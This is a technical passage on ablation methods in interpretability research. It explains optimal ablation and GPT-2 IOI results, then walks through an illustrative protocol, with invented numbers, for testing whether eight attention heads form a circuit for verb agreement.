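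Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the prompt, and *spoofing* is the harm from a replacement value that misleads later layers. To reduce spoofing, they replace a unit's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big)$$

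$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the unit's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant $a$, because the expected loss from random replacements is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

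Li and Janson found the constant for optimal ablation by gradient descent, usually starting from the average. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small separately on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the damage in ordinary single-component ablations came from the replacement values.

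The loss after a large joint ablation also depends on the replacement values. When all but 1,000 connections were replaced with fitted constants, the best IOI circuit's loss was 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampled values.

Using the least harmful constant makes it harder for a set of units to pass a necessity test but easier for it to pass a sufficiency test, where the constants replace everything outside the set. The constants contain no information about the individual prompt, but they can contain information about the task. For example, if most prompts had the same answer, the constants could supply it. A researcher should therefore fit the constants on one set of prompts and test on another, and refit them for each set of units. Some spoofing may also remain, because every possible constant may pass false information to later layers.

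### A protocol for eight heads

Suppose a researcher thinks that eight heads, A to H, determine whether a model with 144 heads outputs "is" or "are". The researcher measures the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, which is 4.0 in the intact model and 0 with every head ablated. The numbers below are invented to show how the tests work together.

1. **Fix the claim.** The researcher chooses the heads using half of the prompts and runs every test on the other half. The claim covers attention heads at all token positions. The replacement value is each head's average over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts.

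2. **Ablate the set.** With all eight heads ablated, the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.0, so the damage is 3.0.

3. **Compare random sets.** The researcher ablates 200 random sets of eight heads, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the original set. Their median damage is 0.2 and the largest is 0.7, so size alone does not explain a loss of 3.0.

4. **Measure other tasks.** The ablation removes 75% of the model's lead on this task but at most 6% on any of ten unrelated tasks, and predictions on ordinary text hardly change.

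5. **Test each member.** Eight heads have 255 non-empty subsets, so the researcher ablates them all, as Quirke did with the 31 subsets of each set of five.

| Heads ablated | Damage |
|---|---|
| A, B or H alone | 0 |
| A and B | 1.4 |
| C, D or E alone | 0.4 each |
| F or G alone | 0.2 each |
| All except H | 3.0 |
| All eight | 3.0 |

Ablating A or B alone does as little damage as ablating H alone, because A and B are redundant with each other. Adding H to an ablated subset never increases the damage, but H might still have a substitute outside the set, so the researcher keeps H in it for now.

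6. **Ablate everything else.** With the other 136 heads ablated, the eight produce a logit difference of 3.4, or 85% of the original. Ablating H as well makes no difference, even after the removal of other members, so the researcher drops it.

7. **Compare responses to damage.** The researcher ablates each subset of the remaining seven heads, once in the full model and once in the circuit alone. Most subsets leave a gap of about 0.6, the same as with no members ablated. But without A and B, the full model still has a logit difference of 2.6 and the circuit only 0.6. Some unit outside the circuit must be helping. The researcher keeps A and B ablated, tests the other heads for growing effects and finds a head, J, whose addition to the circuit reduces the gap from 2.0 to 0.7. The enlarged set then goes through steps 2 to 6 again.

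8. **Change the replacement values.** The researcher repeats the main tests with resampled values and fitted constants. If the fitted constants reduce the damage from the set to 2.2 and the damage from random sets to 0.1, the evidence of necessity holds. If they reduce the damage from the set to 0.1 as well, the original loss came mostly from the averages.

The first pass through steps 2 to 7 takes about 600 ablated runs per prompt, plus the runs for the other tasks and the search for J. Testing every subset quickly becomes impractical as the set grows, so a researcher would have to sample subsets and include those made up of heads with similar roles.

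A set that fails one test may still support a narrower claim. If the eight heads had passed steps 2 to 5 but produced a logit difference of only 0.5 in step 6, the researcher could say that the task depends specifically on them, but not that they perform it without other heads.
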